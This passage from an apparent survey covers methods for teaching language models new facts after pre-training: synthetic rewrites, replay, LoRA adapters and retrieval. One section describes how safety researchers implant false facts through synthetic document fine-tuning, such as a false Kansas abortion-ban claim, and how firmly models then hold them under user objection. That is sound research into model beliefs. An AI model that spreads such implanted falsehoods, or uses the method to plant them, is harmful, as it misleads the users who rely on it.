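EntiGraph adds no information that wasn't in the originals, so its advantage over paraphrasing needs an explanation. Suppose one chapter links a character to a ship and another links the ship to a theft. No sentence links the character to the theft, and a paraphrase won't either. A model that memorises only the links it reads would miss this one, but a text about the character and the theft states it directly. Yang and colleagues model the share of links a model knows after t such texts as

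$$\text{Acc}(t)\approx p+C\Big(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

Here p is the share of links that the originals state, and C sets how much more the model can gain from links that follow from the originals. The sum divides these implied links into groups, with group k making up a share μ(k) of them. Each new text has a chance a<sub>k</sub> of spelling out any given link in group k. Accuracy rises quickly while the new texts cover the links they are most likely to spell out, then slowly, and levels off at p + C. Rewriting can't teach anything that doesn't follow from the originals. The curve fits the measured accuracies closely, but it has so many adjustable parameters that the fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

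The training also affected how much the models made up. Yang and colleagues instruction-tuned the models, then asked them to summarize the articles given only the title and author. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original texts added mainly false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more of the important true claims and only a few false ones.

### How much text does a fact need?

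In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced EntiGraph's two steps with seven fixed prompts for generating texts such as a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. They applied these prompts to 200 short Wikipedia passages and trained Qwen2.5 7B on the results. The model's accuracy without access to the passages rose from 31.3 to 91.3 percent, nearly matching the 91.4 percent it scored when it could read them.

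This took 3,200 rewrites of each passage, or roughly 600,000 tokens to teach about 150 tokens. Accuracy was already 70.7 percent with 27 rewrites per passage, so the last 20 points took over a hundred times as much text. Variety also mattered. Another method, SEAL, which uses RL to train the model that writes the text, did better with very little text, but its output became repetitive and it reached only 74.2 percent with the same number of tokens.

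Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that rewritten documents and synthetic questions with explained answers worked better together than either did alone. Part of the benefit comes from practice in recalling facts. When they trained a model on rewritten QuALITY stories, adding questions about unrelated medical documents improved its answers about the stories. Questions about the stories themselves helped more, so the questions also teach facts.

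They estimate that a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 102 times as much synthetic text as original text to match a system that looks up the answers, and that a model with 1.7 billion needs 813 times as much. Both figures are rough extrapolations from runs with only about 50 times as much text. Their largest run, on 700 million tokens, would take about 18.5 hours on one H100 graphics processor at its theoretical top speed, and probably several times longer in practice. That much computing is practical for a fixed set of documents, but perhaps not every time one of them changes.

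Other methods may need less text. *DKL* (2026) reports that when the model could also consult retrieved passages, synthetic questions and answers half as long as the source gave results within about 2 percent of those with eight times as much text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model devises its own study strategies for each document. Trained this way, models with 8 billion parameters scored 66 percent on a set of SimpleQA questions about Wikipedia articles, compared with about 16 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

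Rewriting can also introduce errors. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the source passage names Kings Canyon Avenue and Clovis Avenue as the main roads of Sunnyside, a neighbourhood of Fresno. A sample rewrite calls these roads the neighbourhood's eastern and southern boundaries, so training on it would teach the model a false fact.

### Does older knowledge suffer?

Tang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU's exam questions fell from 62.3 to 56.0 percent after it trained on 455 million tokens about the QuALITY texts. Training on EntiGraph's text lowered the score by about the same amount. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell only from 71.9 to 70.5 percent, after training on just 11 million tokens about the Wikipedia passages. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) also found that accuracy on seven older tasks fell as the number of rewrites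 rose from 1 to 40, with the largest drop for text written as synthetic instructions.

The usual protection is replay, which means mixing some ordinary pre-training text into the new data. Yang and colleagues and Han and colleagues both used it. Tang and colleagues left it out so that they could compare the texts themselves. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes replay as widely used and often effective. But *How do language models learn facts?* found that replay only partly prevented the loss of facts about invented people, and Han and colleagues write that forgetting in their setting needs further study.

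General exams like MMLU are also a poor test for interference, because interference should mainly damage facts that resemble the new ones. A model that has learned 265 stories could keep its MMLU score and still confuse those stories with others it knew. To detect such confusion, a study would have to ask the base model about similar stories before training and repeat the questions afterward.

Another approach is to store the new facts in weights that older facts hardly use. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses a model with memory layers, which hold many slots and read only a few of them for any input. Training updates only the slots most relevant to the new text. On factual questions, this gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA. Most models don't have such layers, but Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving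 Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added them to Qwen2.5 0.5B, which then learned new facts with little forgetting. It isn't yet clear whether this works in large models.

### How many facts fit in an adapter?

Unlike memory slots, the weights that LoRA adds, called an adapter, affect every answer. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts from DBpedia that it had not known. Their adapter had a rank of 1, the smallest possible, and added about 1.8 million weights to the model's 8 billion.

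The model learned all of 500 facts and 98 percent of 3,000, so capacity was not the limit. (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) examines more generally how many bits an adapter can hold per weight.) But learning far fewer facts damaged the model's other knowledge. Of 2,732 facts that it had always got right, 5 became unknown after it learned one new fact, and 409 (15 percent) after it learned ten. The models trained on ten facts also gave one answer, the French town of Alençon, 9,393 times. These results may be partly due to the learning rate, which was 20 times higher than the one Kaplan and colleagues used for full fine-tuning.

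Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing in facts the model already knows. Adding ten known facts for each of 3,000 new ones reduced the share of questions on which the model got less reliable from 23.5 to 14.9 percent. But the model learned only 48 percent of the new facts in the same ten epochs, so some of the protection probably came from learning less.

Before training, the model declined about 15 percent of the test questions, with phrases such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on a single new fact it declined under 4 percent, and after training on ten it declined none. Training on one new fact and ten known ones also eliminated refusals. Unfamiliar answers therefore can't be the only reason the refusals disappeared, and training on plain answers to familiar questions may be enough to stop a model from abstaining. A method that protects every known fact could still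 make the model stop declining questions.

### How firmly does a model hold a fact it learned late?

Some safety researchers deliberately teach models false facts. This is a demanding test of learning after pre-training, because the new fact often has to displace a true one. They use a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as true, and the target model trains on them as if they were pre-training text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, for each false claim. One claim was that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they in fact rejected. The researchers then used multiple-choice and open-ended questions to test whether the models believed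 the claims.

A model that repeats a claim may still drop it when a user objects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared three ways of making a model accept a false fact:

- training on 10,000 documents about that fact, with a separate model for each of 25 facts;
- training a model to treat whatever facts its prompt lists as true, using 200 to 500 documents per fact;
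- simply stating the fact in the prompt of an untrained model.

When the user disputed a fact over several turns, models trained on documents about that fact held to it most firmly. Models trained to accept facts from the prompt held to it better than untrained models but still gave way.

A fact learned after pre-training can therefore be more than a memorised answer to one question. This helps developers whose documents are accurate, but it also means that users could find it hard to correct an error like the one about Sunnyside if enough of the rewrites repeat it. Each of these models learned a single false fact, so the experiment can't show what happens to the rest of a model's knowledge when it learns thousands of facts this way. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which compares document training with prompting and with direct edits to the weights, also mostly implants one fact at a time.

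### Looking facts up instead

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages in the prompt. The weights don't change, so the model can't lose any facts. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared RAG with fine-tuning as ways of giving a model new knowledge. It tested training on paraphrases of Wikipedia articles, which brought no consistent improvement, according to Yang and colleagues. For some years, training seemed unable to match retrieval. EntiGraph's 56.2 percent on QuALITY was still below the 60.4 percent that Llama 3 8B scored with retrieval and no further training, though combining the two raised accuracy to 62.6 percent.

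Han and colleagues passed that ceiling in five of six comparisons. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

| Documents | Model | Trained, no retrieval | Untrained, with retrieval | Trained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (QuALITY) | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| Stories (QuALITY) | Qwen3 8B | 70.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| Clinical documents | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.2 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
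| Clinical documents | Qwen3 8B | 76.7 | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| Financial documents | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6 | 48.0 | 54.3 |
| Financial documents | Qwen3 8B | 55.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 |

The differences between training and retrieval are small. The financial test has only 150 questions, so a 3-point gap there is about five questions. The gain from combining the two is more convincing because it appears in every row.

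These comparisons also depend on how well the model uses text it is given. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the whole article for each QuALITY question, it answered 86.1 percent correctly, far above any figure in the table for stories. Without the article, it answered 51.3 percent correctly. The articles average only about 5,000 tokens, so a developer who can use a stronger model would gain more from giving it the text than from training a small model to remember it.

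### Choosing a route

Retrieval is the best default when facts change often, when users need to check a source, or when someone may later ask for a document's removal. Replacing a document takes no training, whereas removing a fact from the weights is difficult. However, retrieval needs a search for each question, and irrelevant passages can mislead the model. It also works less well when an answer depends on many scattered passages, because the search may return only some of them.

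Continued pre-training suits a large, stable collection of facts that users ask about constantly, especially if the model has to work without a search system. It makes little sense for a few facts, because each one needs so much text. The evidence favours using varied rewrites of the source text, some practice questions and replay of earlier training data, with retrieval as well where possible.

Self-distillation suits an SFT set that contains new facts worth keeping. If the new facts are incidental, a developer can remove them, stop training early or perhaps update only the attention layers. An adapter is convenient for trying a small update, but the developer should test it on known facts that resemble the new ones and on questions the model should decline.
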